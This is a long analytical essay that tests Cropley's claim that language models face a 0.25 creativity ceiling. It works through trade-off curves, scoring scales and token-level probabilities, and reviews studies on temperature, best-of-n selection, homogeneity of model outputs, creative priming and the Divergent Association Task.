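The comparison shows that GPT-5, with one short prompt and one attempt, wrote a poem that two experts found conventional and weaker than an experienced poet's. One pair of poems cannot show how often this would happen. Two readers guessing at random would both identify the AI poem one time in four. The experts also knew that one of the poems was by AI, so their guesses about which one it was may have affected their opinion of its quality. The comparison was also uneven, because Holyoak picked a poem he had spent months on, while GPT-5 had no chance to revise. He acknowledges that better prompts or fine-tuning could improve AI poetry, and that a model trained on many similar poems might even have written "The Sifter".

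The study also cannot show that GPT-5's poem was bland because the model had no feelings. Cropley could attribute the blandness to the model's reliance on likely words, and a supporter of recombination could point out that nobody had generated a hundred drafts and chosen the best. Holyoak's own account describes some recombination and selection. He listed words such as "dreamer", "weaver" and "drifter", then dropped or changed most of them. One of his images, "last year's first snowflake", began with a word he found in a rhyming dictionary, and it never snows where he lives. But the fire, the sea grass and his son's gaze came from his life. To separate these explanations, researchers would need many poems, equal chances to revise, and some way to vary how the models select their drafts. Larger contests between models and professional writers at least avoid relying on a single pair.

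### The three views compared

Cropley and the supporters of recombination disagree about how good a machine's unaided work can become, and experiments can help settle that question. Runco disagrees with both about what "creative" means. A brilliant novel by a model working alone would refute Cropley, but Runco could still call it artificial creativity.

Evidence about people is a more serious threat to the process view. Pearson and colleagues report that, according to Boden and Langland-Hassan, artists often work without a clear idea of what they are making. If so, conscious intention may not be essential to human creativity either. Holyoak's version is also partly testable, because he expects readers to think less of a poem once they learn that AI wrote it.

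| View | What counts as creative | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropley's ceiling | A product that is both effective and novel | Models of the current design will never produce professional-level work unaided | A model that produces such work without human editing or selection |
| Recombination and selection | A new combination of existing ideas that proves valuable | Wider generation and better selection can raise machine work to any human level | Machine work that stays below professional level however many drafts a model writes and however well it chooses |
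| Human process | Work that expresses the creator's own intentions, feelings and experience | AI may match many human products, but people will value its art less when they learn its origin | Clearly creative human work done without such intentions or feelings, or readers who do not care that a poem came from AI |

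## Does the arithmetic support the ceiling?

Cropley's central calculation is correct. If a product's novelty always equals one minus its effectiveness, its creativity score cannot be higher than 0.25. But this limits language models only if they trade novelty for effectiveness at that rate, and if the probability of a word shows how well it fits. Cropley also needs to explain why the trade-off limits machines more than people, and needs a way to compare the two on one scale.

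### A trade-off need not be a straight line

Novelty can fall as effectiveness rises without the two adding up to 1. A negative correlation shows how closely the scores follow a falling line, but not how high the line is. Suppose four ideas have effectiveness scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and novelty scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The correlation is -1, the strongest possible negative correlation, yet every idea has a creativity score of at least 0.54, more than twice Cropley's maximum.

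Cropley sets the height by fixing both ends of his line, where one quality is complete and the other absent. Between those ends, the scores could still follow a curve, such as:

N = 1 - E^k

Here k sets the shape of the curve, and k = 1 gives Cropley's line. The creativity score becomes E - E^(k+1), which is highest when E^k equals 1/(k+1).

| Shape (k) | Effectiveness at the best point | Novelty at the best point | Maximum creativity score |
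|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.148 |
| 1 (Cropley's line) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.577 | 0.667 | 0.385 |
| 5 | 0.699 | 0.833 | 0.582 |
| 10 | 0.787 | 0.909 | 0.715 |

On all of these curves, novelty falls as effectiveness rises, but at different rates. When effectiveness is 0.5, novelty is 0.29 on the first curve and 0.75 on the third. The maximum approaches 1 as k grows and 0 as k shrinks.

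The maximum could also fall if Cropley replaced the line with information theory's usual measure of surprise, which adds one bit each time a probability halves. If a word's effectiveness equals its probability, and ten bits of surprise (about one chance in a thousand) count as full novelty, the highest possible creativity score is 0.053. If five bits count as full novelty, it is 0.106.

Any smooth curve between Cropley's two ends has a maximum below 1, so some ceiling remains whichever curve is used. Cropley could make this point in reply, though neither Dolan nor the university reports him doing so. But his conclusion about professionals depends on how high that ceiling is. If professional work begins at 0.25, a model on the curve with k = 2 could reach it.

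Finding the real shape requires ratings of actual output. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a paperclip. Ten people recruited online rated each answer for originality, surprise and utility on sliders from 0 to 100. Because some raters are more generous than others, the researchers converted each rating into standard deviations above or below that rater's average.

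Utility had a correlation of -0.49 with originality and -0.64 with surprise, so these models do face a fairly strong trade-off. But squaring the correlations shows that differences in utility account for only about 24% of the variation in originality and 41% of the variation in surprise. On Cropley's line, they would account for all of it. Disagreement among raters adds some scatter, so the true correlations are probably stronger. The converted ratings also cannot show whether any answer was above Cropley's line, because a score of 0 means average for that rater, not worthless.

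The study mainly aimed to make models more original without retraining them. The researchers found the internal weights that mattered more for prompts such as "Surprise me" than for prompts such as "Be precise", and made them larger. One altered model proposed turning a book into a giant marimba, which raters found very original and surprising but less useful than average. Overall, originality and surprise rose and utility fell, as we would expect from a trade-off. The altered models' answers covered a 15.2% larger range of combined scores, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether models can move to a better trade-off curve or only along their current one.

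Orwig (2025), in *A sweet spot creative ideation*, found another sign of a trade-off. In three tasks, ideas further in meaning from the prompt were rated more creative, but only up to a point. This fits Cropley's picture of a peak somewhere in the middle. However, all the curves in the table have such a peak, so finding one does not show how high it is.

### A likely word and a fitting word

Suppose a story has reached the words "She opened the box and found", and twenty endings suit it equally well, among them a ring, a letter and a dead moth. A model gives each a probability of 0.05. If effectiveness equals probability, each ending has an effectiveness of 0.05, a novelty of 0.95 and a creativity score of 0.0475. But all twenty endings fit well. If readers would rate the effectiveness of each at 0.9, its creativity score should be 0.855.

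The probabilities are low because there are many good endings, not because the endings are bad. On this reading of the formula, every continuation becomes less effective as a story opens up more possibilities. An ending so obvious that the model gives it a probability of 0.95 also scores 0.0475, but because its novelty is low rather than its effectiveness.

Cropley could reply that each word should be compared with the most likely one, though he doesn't say this in either published account. All twenty endings would then have an effectiveness of 1. But Cropley's line would give them a novelty of 0, even though no reader could guess which one was coming. Leaving their novelty at 0.95 would be more sensible, but their creativity score would then be 0.95, which would remove the ceiling.

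Other formulas avoid the problem by measuring the two qualities separately. *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (Simonton, 2012) multiplies novelty, utility and surprise, adapting the criteria patent examiners use. *Defining Creativity* (2016) starts from an idea's initial probability, its final utility and how much its creator already knew about that utility. An idea that was very unlikely to occur to anyone can therefore be useful or useless. *Creative outcome implausible utility* (Tsao, Ting and Johnson, 2019) defines a creative outcome as "implausible utility", meaning that it is unlikely but useful.

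*Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) scores language models by multiplying novelty by quality, as Cropley does, but it measures the quality of their answers with a separate function for each task. A given improvement in quality raises the score more when novelty is high. The formula doesn't require quality to fall as novelty rises, so researchers have to measure whether it does.

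Another difficulty is deciding whose expectations determine what is novel. Zou and Xu (2026) argue in *Calibrated Surprise* that the best choices in fiction seem unlikely at first but almost unavoidable once one considers everything the story requires. In their example from the film *L.A. Confidential*, a detective called Ed insults a film star in a bar because he mistakes her for a prostitute who has had surgery to look like the star. The film has prepared for this mistake by telling the audience about a prostitution ring that offers such lookalikes. Ed knows little about Hollywood, and his partner, who recognises her, enjoys a dramatic scene too much to warn him.

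Zou and Xu measure this quality as mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about a choice before considering what the story requires, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If 1,024 choices seem equally likely at first, the uncertainty is 10 bits. If the story's requirements leave only two of them, 1 bit remains and the mutual information is 9 bits. A random choice scores 0, because the requirements rule nothing out and all 10 bits remain. A cliché also scores low, because there is little uncertainty to begin with.

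Cropley might object, although he has not done so publicly, that the model and the reader have the same earlier text, so whatever that text makes likely for the model should not surprise the reader. But the audience of *L.A. Confidential* has seen everything that explains Ed's mistake and is still surprised. Readers and viewers do not work out everything that follows from what they know, so a model could give a high probability to a twist that few readers see coming.

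The evidence for Zou and Xu's measure is thin. They used a small language model, Qwen1.5-7B, to calculate it for 20 good literary passages and a deliberately damaged version of each. The good passage scored higher in all 20 pairs. This shows that the measure can detect damaged writing, but not that it can distinguish a brilliant passage from a competent one. They also claim that any choice that satisfies every requirement of a story is automatically surprising. This does not follow, because "Year" is almost the only word that fits after "Happy New", and it is not surprising.

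Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested the link between probability and creativity more directly. They took 50 passages of about 400 words from fiction in the *New Yorker*. Two open models, OLMo and the newer and larger OLMo-2, then wrote passages based on summaries of the same stories. Twenty-six professional writers read the passages closely and judged whether selected phrases made sense by themselves, fitted the passage and were novel. A phrase counted as creative if the writer judged that it met all three criteria. Including a small extra set of passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, the study collected 8,618 judgments of 2,783 phrases.

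The researchers calculated each phrase's predictability from how often its words followed one another in the trillions of tokens of text used to train the OLMo models. Less predictable phrases were more likely to be creative, and an increase of one standard deviation in unpredictability roughly doubled the odds. But about a quarter of the creative phrases were more predictable than average, including "Even when you're here, you're not here", from one of the *New Yorker* stories. The words are ordinary, but the writer who chose the phrase admired what it revealed about the narrator's relationship with his partner.

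At the other extreme, the writers did not find the most unpredictable quarter of phrases creative in about 91% of their judgments. Some of these phrases did not fit, such as GPT-5's description of someone praying "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". But the writers marked only about 8% of phrases overall as not fitting the passage. Most of the unpredictable phrases must therefore have made sense in context without striking the writers as novel, which is a problem for both halves of Cropley's link.

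The measure of predictability differs slightly from the one Cropley has in mind, because it uses only the longest run of preceding words that also appears in the training text, while a language model uses all the preceding text. Still, *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) found a similar problem with perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is. It compared creative and uncreative examples from several fields and concluded that perplexity reflects fluency rather than novelty.

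### People make the trade-off too

The people in Sun and colleagues' study also tended to make their ideas less useful as they made them more novel, so this trade-off alone cannot explain why machines would stop at amateur level. Lav Varshney, who led the development of IBM's recipe-inventing system Chef Watson, has studied the trade-off as a limit on all creators. The University of Illinois describes his project as asking how creative any system can be, "whether human, machine, or hybrid". It compares the limits he sought to those that thermodynamics sets on engines and information theory sets on communication.

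In *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity* (2019), Varshney derives a limit on how novel and how good work can be at the same time if it is made by combining existing elements. He measures novelty by Bayesian surprise, which is how much a new item changes the overall distribution of what already exists. As an illustration, a tenth recipe unlike the nine before it changes the distribution by 0.15 bits, while a thousandth recipe just as unlike the 999 before it changes it by only 0.0014 bits. Varshney's limit also depends on the maturity of the field, so the same creator could face different limits in an old field and a new one, whereas Cropley's ceiling is 0.25 in every field.

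The limit is similar in form to the capacity-cost relationship in information theory, which gives the most information a channel can carry at a given cost, such as the power a radio transmitter uses. Each extra unit of power adds less capacity, so the curve never dips below a straight line between two of its points. If the limit on creativity has the same shape and runs between the same two ends as Cropley's line, its highest creativity score must be at least 0.25, the figure Cropley gives as the ceiling.

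Varshney extends the result to audiences with varied tastes and to cases where a creator can only estimate quality from examples. Human writers face both conditions too. To defend his conclusion in these terms, Cropley would have to show that the best people come close to the limit while models remain far below it.

Cropley gave part of an answer in the University of South Australia's announcement, where he said skilled people can occasionally succeed but models cannot. A loose trade-off leaves room for such exceptions. The best support for treating people and models differently comes from Saakyan and colleagues. They found that unpredictable phrases were less likely than predictable ones to fit their context in the models' passages, but equally likely to fit in the *New Yorker* passages. For each standard deviation increase in unpredictability, the odds that a phrase fitted fell by about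 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2, the newer and larger model.

GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 showed a similar pattern. Their phrases had about half the odds of being judged creative that the *New Yorker* phrases had, but each model wrote only five passages, and the difference from human writers was not statistically significant.

This comparison favours the human writers, though. They had presumably revised their stories, and the magazine had chosen the stories from many submissions and edited them. Revision, selection and editing would have removed much of the unusual wording that did not fit. The models each wrote from a summary and had no editor. Cropley leaves out human editing when he considers what a model can do, so a fair comparison would use people's unedited drafts or let the models select and revise their own.

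Other evidence suggests that the trade-off is built into current models. When Schapiro and colleagues altered models to give more varied answers, the models' accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by about three percentage points. The loss was slightly larger when the researchers tried to leave alone the weights that mattered for the test. They could not tell whether this was due to the models' architecture or to their own method of finding those weights. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that whatever helps a model write creatively also makes it more likely to state falsehoods.

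These results are good reasons to think that more original answers from today's models tend to be less useful. They do not show that usefulness always falls enough to keep models below 0.25. A correlation of -0.49 allows an occasional answer that is both original and useful, just as the correlation for people does. Only the straight line rules out such an answer from a model, and Cropley assumes that line rather than deriving it from how models work.

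### What a score of 0.25 means

The Four C levels have no numerical values, so placing the start of professional work at 0.25 requires scoring human work first. The result depends on the scale used, because a scale that can rank work may not be suitable for multiplying scores.

Multiplying ratings requires, among other things, a scale with a true zero. Suppose judges rate one idea 5 for novelty and 1 for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and rate another idea 2 for each. The products are 5 and 4, so the first idea scores higher. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same judgments would be 4 and 0 for the first idea and 1 and 1 for the second. The products would then be 0 and 1, so the second idea would score higher. Cropley's scale does start at 0, but someone still has to decide what counts as no effectiveness at all.

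The ceiling also depends on how the effectiveness scores are spaced. Suppose judges keep Cropley's ranking of works by effectiveness but replace each score with its square root. A work that scored 0.64 now scores 0.8, while the best work still scores 1 and the worst 0. This turns Cropley's straight line into the curve with k = 2 and raises the ceiling from 0.25 to 0.385, although the works are the same. To defend a ceiling of 0.25, Cropley needs a reason to prefer the original spacing.

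Researchers have not agreed on such a spacing. In *The Importance of Separating Appropriateness into Impact and Feasibility*, Chan and Schunn (2023) point out that researchers measure appropriateness, another name for effectiveness, in widely varying ways. They propose dividing it into impact, which is how much difference an idea would make, and feasibility, which is how practical it is. A plan to end traffic jams by giving every commuter a helicopter might score high on impact and low on feasibility, so its effectiveness would depend on how a researcher combined the two.

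Adding criteria also changes what a score means. A work that scores 0.7 on both novelty and effectiveness has a creativity score of 0.49. If the formula also includes surprise, as Simonton's does, and the work scores 0.7 on it, the product is 0.343. Splitting utility into impact and feasibility, each at 0.7, lowers the product to 0.24, which puts the same good work below Cropley's boundary only because the formula has more terms.

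Kim and Runco propose a weighted geometric mean instead of a simple product:

C = E^w × N^(1-w)

The weight w can vary with the context. If both qualities matter equally, w is 0.5 and the score is the square root of Cropley's score. The ranking of works stays the same, but the ceiling rises to 0.5. If effectiveness matters four times as much as novelty, w is 0.8 and the ceiling on the same straight line is 0.61.

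Cropley's best defence is that none of this matters if people and models are on the same scale, because changing the scale would then move the ceiling and the professional boundary together. He does not make this argument in either published account, though his comparison with human data relies on something like it.

The defence works only if the scores for people and models come from the same procedure. Suppose researchers used a language model to calculate the probability of each word in *Frankenstein* and treated that probability as the word's effectiveness. By the same algebra, no word could score above 0.25, so Mary Shelley, an example of Big-C creativity, would have the same ceiling as a chatbot. Cropley could reply that a human novel should be judged by expert readers instead of word probabilities. But expert readers can judge a model's story too, and their scores do not have to fall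 on his line.

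## Does a limit on single words limit whole works?

Readers judge a whole story, but Cropley's formula scores the choice of a single token. To apply his ceiling to a story, he needs a rule for combining the scores of hundreds or thousands of tokens. Neither Dolan nor the University of South Australia describes one, and the obvious rules give very different results.

### Scoring a text of 100 tokens

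The probability a language model gives a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*). Suppose a text has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. If effectiveness equals probability, each token has a creativity score of 0.25, the highest Cropley's formula allows. But the whole text has a probability of 0.5^100, or about 8 × 10^-31, so its novelty is almost 1 and its effectiveness and creativity are both almost 0.

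| Length of text (each token has probability 0.5) | Probability of the whole text | Creativity score of the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 tokens | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 10 tokens | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100 tokens | 8 × 10^-31 | 8 × 10^-31 |

For the 100-token text to score 0.25 as a whole, its tokens would need a typical probability of about 0.993. The most creative text would then be one in which nearly every word was almost certain, such as a nursery rhyme the model had memorised. Any human novel would score almost 0 by the same method.

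Cropley could avoid this by averaging the tokens' scores, but then a story would count as no more creative than its typical word.

### Original words and original plans

"Growling cloud" gets a low effectiveness score when a model chooses it as a place for a cat to sit. Suppose the story then describes a cat that lives on a thunderstorm and comes down only to eat. The phrase now fits well, although its probability when the model chose it has not changed. Next-token probability is calculated only from the preceding text, so it doesn't reflect how later text can make a word more effective.

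A story can also be original without using any unusual words. For example, the narrator could be a hotel porter who describes each guest's arrival in plain sentences and never mentions anyone leaving. Readers who notice may find the story chilling, but scoring individual tokens would miss its originality, which comes from what the porter leaves out.

Cropley could reply that a model has to choose its plot through tokens too. That is true, but many different texts can have the same plot. Tan and colleagues therefore estimate the probability of an idea by adding up the probabilities of all the sampled texts that express it:

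probability of an idea = sum of the probabilities of the texts that express it

An idea can be very common even if every wording of it is rare. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 604 made the clichéd comparison of time to a river, though the exact wording of a long answer might never occur again.

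Tan and colleagues also tested whether ideas are a better unit than words for measuring variety. They sampled ten possible next steps in solving a problem, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how evenly the model spread its probability over the groups. They call this semantic entropy. On 50 problems about unusual uses of everyday objects, semantic entropy scored 0.56 for agreement with people's judgments of which model had the broader ideas, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Word-based measures scored between 0.34 and 0.37. Larger and newer models did not consistently have higher semantic entropy.

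### What temperature changes

Temperature acts on one token at a time, so it may vary a story's wording more than its plan. In 2024, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story" for their paper *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* They collected 100 stories at each of seven temperatures, from almost 0 to 2, and compared them with the story the model wrote under greedy decoding. The stories written at high temperatures were not much further in meaning from the greedy story than those written at lower temperatures. The researchers concluded that a higher temperature makes an unusual story more likely to appear in a small sample but does not give the model access to a new range of stories.

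Thirty-six people then rated 31 of the stories on five-point scales. For each increase of 1 in temperature, novelty rose by about 0.3 points, and the stories became about 0.2 points harder to follow. These effects are small and come from one prompt and one old model. The researchers also limited the model to its 50 most likely tokens at each step, which ruled out the strangest choices.

Tan and colleagues later found that raising the temperature increased the range of ideas at each step of a solution. But Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found that it did little to make the plots of whole stories more varied. A random choice of word might change a character's name or the weather without changing the plot.

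The loss of quality at higher temperatures also varies. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) reports that raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1 made a model's molecules more diverse without reducing the share that were valid. Above 1, the model broke more of the constraints. *p-less Sampling* (2025) reports that the quality of creative writing generally fell as the temperature rose under most methods of choosing tokens, but stayed fairly stable under the paper's own method. These results show that more randomness need not lower quality at a fixed rate, but they do not refute Cropley's straight line, because greater variety across works does not mean that each work is more novel.

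With unrestricted sampling, a model can write the same texts at a temperature of 1 as at 2, though some may take far more drafts to appear. The quality of its best work therefore depends partly on how many drafts it writes.

### Choosing among many drafts

Suppose 1% of a model's drafts reach a professional standard. The chance that a set of n drafts contains at least one of them is:

1 - (1 - 0.01)^n

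If each draft independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 drafts succeeds is 1 - 0.99^300, or about 95%. The real success rate may be lower. The study behind the University of Essex's *AI creativity may have peaked and could be getting worse* (2025) found that only 0.28% of AI answers reached the level of the top 10% of human answers. At that rate, a 95% chance of at least one success would require about 1,070 answers. The study's models are no longer current, and its short test answers are much easier to produce in bulk than stories.

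The calculation also assumes the same success rate for every prompt. If a model succeeded with 10% of its drafts for one prompt in ten and never for the others, its overall rate would still be 1%. But 300 drafts for any of those other prompts would contain no success. Such gaps are more likely if the model keeps producing the same few ideas.

Someone or something must then find a good draft. When most drafts are ordinary, success depends heavily on how reliably the judge rejects them. Suppose 3 of the 300 drafts are good, and a judge approves 90% of good drafts and 5% of the rest. The judge will approve about 3 good drafts and 15 ordinary ones, so an approved draft has only about a 15% chance of being good. If the judge approved just 0.5% of the ordinary drafts, the chance would be about 65%.

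*Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that methods that search through many ideas depend on good ways to evaluate them. This is hard in fiction, and Thennal D K and Hatzel cite research showing that direct judgments of the creativity of AI writing are often wrong or inconsistent.

Choosing the best of many drafts would not help if Cropley's ceiling of 0.25 applied to every draft. Cropley says that a model "never will" produce truly original and effective work, which implies a success rate of 0, not just a low one. A run of 300 failures would be weak evidence for that, because a model with a 1% success rate would still have about a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row.

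### Learning to plan a punchline

A better argument for a limit on originality concerns how models learn. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite this joke: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the joke's inventor has to think of it before choosing the spies and the shoes. The researchers argue that training a model to predict the next token is a poor way to teach this kind of planning.

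They tested the idea on simple artificial tasks. In one, the training data came from a hidden network of parents and children. Each example named two children and then their parent, and the model had to produce new examples of the same kind. The easiest method is to choose a parent first and then two of its children, even though the parent is written last.

A model in ordinary training does not learn to choose the parent first. By the time it has to predict the parent, it has already seen both children, so it only needs to look up the parent they share. It must instead learn which children can follow which others, pair by pair. With 10 parents and 100 children each, there are 1,000 links between parents and children but roughly 100,000 ordered pairs of siblings, so the model needs far more data to learn the task.

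The researchers scored each model by the share of its outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. They compared ordinary training with a method that makes a model predict many tokens at once, without seeing the correct earlier ones. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma v1, the second method raised the score nearly fivefold on the two tasks that involved finding connections. After ordinary training, the model's main fault was repeating memorised examples.

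This supports the view that next-token training can restrict originality. But Gemma still wrote one token at a time after the new training. The improvement came from a change in how it learned, whereas Cropley's argument is about how a model chooses words when it writes.

Nagarajan and colleagues also put a random string of characters before each training example. New strings later led the model to varied and original outputs, even under greedy decoding, where it always chooses the most likely token. A sequence of likely tokens can therefore form an original result, at least in a small artificial task.

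The researchers describe next-token learning as inefficient in these tasks, not incapable of solving them, and expect the gap to shrink with more data. They don't claim to have found a ceiling. Training a much smaller model to predict many tokens at once produced smaller gains or none. They did not test reinforcement learning or models that reason in writing before they answer. They also say that the skills in their tasks are necessary for creativity but far from sufficient.

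### How alike are the models' ideas?

If training makes models repeat familiar patterns, their answers should resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made this similarity widely known. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers reportedly formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that this description was wrong but the repetition was real. In their own sample, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver, and there were many rarer comparisons, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. They tried 12 topics, and time produced some of the least varied answers. The original researchers also shared a set of answers from 43 models with them, and 90.2% of those used a river.

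Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned how the original study measured similarity. It compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. They instead compared pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still passed the original study's 0.8 threshold for strong similarity. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some unexplained similarity remains. Without human answers to the same prompts, nobody can say how unusual it is.

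Other studies do have a human comparison. CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, describes a word-based creativity test taken by more than 100,000 people. GPT-4 used "microscope" in 70% of its answers, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. Because this compares one model with many people, it shows how little GPT-4 varied between attempts but doesn't measure how much models vary as a group.

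Thennal D K and Hatzel compared plots across ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, along with popular human stories of 200 to 300 words. Each model wrote two stories for each prompt. An automatic method then chose which of two stories had a plot closer to that of a reference story. It agreed with human judges on 82% of a sample of 100 comparisons.

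When a person's story and a model's story were compared with a reference story written by a model, the person's was closer only 9% to 17% of the time. Even when another person had written the reference story, the person's was closer only 31% of the time. The researchers conclude that the most advanced models write a kind of average story, which is fairly close to many human stories but doesn't capture how those stories differ.

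Smaller studies describe similar patterns. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) describes a recurring plot in Chinese models' fiction, in which a hero sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that different models' ideas lean heavily towards digital technology. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) notes that models' stories can share plot elements even when their wording differs.

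This is better evidence for Cropley's complaint about "expected and unsurprising" work than the probability of any single word, because it concerns what happens in the stories. But it describes only what models usually write, and several groups have tried to make them write something else.

### Training a model to prompt another model

Some methods make output more diverse without new training. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having a model think in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1 gave about as much diversity as having it think in English at a temperature of 2. But Thennal D K and Hatzel found that negative prompting, which tells a model what to avoid, did little to vary the plots.

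Developers can also reward a model for creative answers, or fine-tune it on authors' books. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, argue that rewarding answers directly leads to a "creative paradox". Rewarding a model for an original answer makes it more likely to give similar answers, so the idea stops being original.

Their solution uses two models. For each prompt, a priming model writes a short piece of advice, called a primer. A second model reads the prompt and the primer and writes the answer. Training changes only the priming model, so it never makes a particular answer more likely in the model that writes the answers. The reward for a primer has three parts:

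reward = creativity of the answers × variety of the answers × quality and variety of the primers

The researchers measured an answer's creativity by multiplying its quality by its deviation, which is its distance in meaning from the untrained model's answers to the same prompt. They measured quality and deviation separately, so unlike Cropley they did not assume that one must fall as the other rises.

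One prompt asked for the first thing a time traveller notices in a new era. The untrained model, Qwen3-8B, described a shimmering sky and floating platforms. The primer advised choosing a single object that should not exist in that era, and the answer became an obsidian tablet with strands of glowing metal in its cracks. Another prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. In two sample stories, the untrained model called the girl Lila and made the dog a golden retriever called Max. Lila was also the name GPT-3.5 used most often in Vinchon and colleagues' study. With a primer, one story was about Maya trying to adjust an old kitchen scale.

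The researchers tested the system on 100 prompts, with 64 answers to each. They discarded answers that were below the untrained model's average quality for that prompt or too close to one of the untrained model's answers, then counted how many clearly different answers remained. For comparison, they trained the same model directly with two other methods, DARLING and DGRPO, which reward answers for being both good and varied. All three methods in the table also had a reward for deviation.

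| Method | Average quality (out of 100) | Diversity (out of 100) | Creative and distinct answers (out of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 90.5 | 12.3 | not applicable |
| DGRPO | 77.3 | 34.0 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 88.4 | 18.0 | 16.4 |
| Creative priming | 85.7 | 33.4 | 22.8 |

Creative priming still reduced quality somewhat, but much less than DGRPO did for almost the same diversity. When the researchers gave DGRPO more answers to learn from in each round, its results improved up to a point and then worsened, as the creative paradox would predict. They did not run that test on DARLING, the stronger competing method on the final count.

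The priming model also worked with four commercial models not used to train it: two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5-nano). They gave 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers as before, and the average quality of the answers rose slightly. Sonnet 4.6, for example, went from 2.8 distinct answers out of 64 to 28.5, while its quality score rose from 90.2 to 94.3.

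More variety therefore came with higher quality scores, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed trade-off. However, a language model gave those scores, and surprise was one of the scoring criteria, so some of the increase could reflect novelty instead of effectiveness.

Creative priming is an example of the reinforcement learning for novelty that Dolan suggests for later research. It needs no human editor or new architecture, since the priming model is also an ordinary language model. But Albalak and colleagues acknowledge that a primer can only draw out what the second model can already write.

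Their measure of novelty also compares a model's answer only with that model's own earlier answers, so an answer can count as new even if thousands of people have had the same idea. The researchers chose this measure because it is nearly impossible to check whether an idea is new to humanity. They add that the difference between new to the model and new to humanity matters less as models are trained on more of what people have written. But a model's usual answers reflect only a small part of its training text, so it could give a different answer by repeating something old from that text. Nagarajan and colleagues could rule this out because they had made the training data themselves.

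No people answered the same prompts, and no professional writers judged the results, so a count of 22.8 cannot be placed on Cropley's scale or in the Four C model. The prompts mostly called for short answers, such as a joke or a five-sentence story. Nobody has yet shown that a primer can vary the plots of longer stories. A higher temperature and negative prompting did little to vary them.

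## How models score on psychologists' tests of creativity

Researchers can give people and models the same standard creativity tests and score both in the same way. Most of these tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas from one starting point. Studies since 2023 have usually found that models score above the average person and below the best people. This pattern resembles the ceiling Cropley describes, but it may hold only for the models tested, and some of the tests measure little more than novelty.

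### The Divergent Association Task

In the Divergent Association Task, test-takers name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. Proper nouns and technical terms do not count. A program scores the first seven valid words by the average distance in meaning between them, so the task needs no human judges.

The distances come from GloVe, a system that represents each word as a list of numbers, calculated from how often words appear near one another in a huge collection of web text. "Cat" and "dog" appear near similar words, so their lists are similar and the distance between them is small. In the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*, Jay Olson, who designed the task, contrasts that pair with "cat" and "thimble", which are further apart.

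score = 100 × average of (1 - similarity) over all pairs of words

Seven words make 21 pairs, but three words are enough to show the method. The distances below are invented.

| Words | Distances between the pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog, thimble | 0.25, 0.80, 0.85 | 63 |
| cat, justice, thimble | 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 | 88 |

Replacing "dog" with "justice" raises the score by 25 points. Real scores usually fall between 50 and 100.

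### A comparison with 100,000 people

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with 100,000 people from five English-speaking countries. Each model took the test 500 times. The human sample was split equally between men and women and among five age groups, but the participants had found the test's website through news articles, social media or friends, so they may have been unusually interested in creativity.

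GPT-4 scored above the human average, and Gemini Pro scored about the same as people. GPT-4-turbo, a later version, did worse than GPT-4 and used the word "ocean" in more than 90% of its answers.

The researchers posted a preprint, *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models*, on 13 May 2024, but *Scientific Reports* didn't publish the study until 21 January 2026. The models in the main tests were therefore about two years old by then. The published version adds a wider comparison with models from January 2023 to June 2025. Several of those beat the average person, but none averaged as high as the top half of people.

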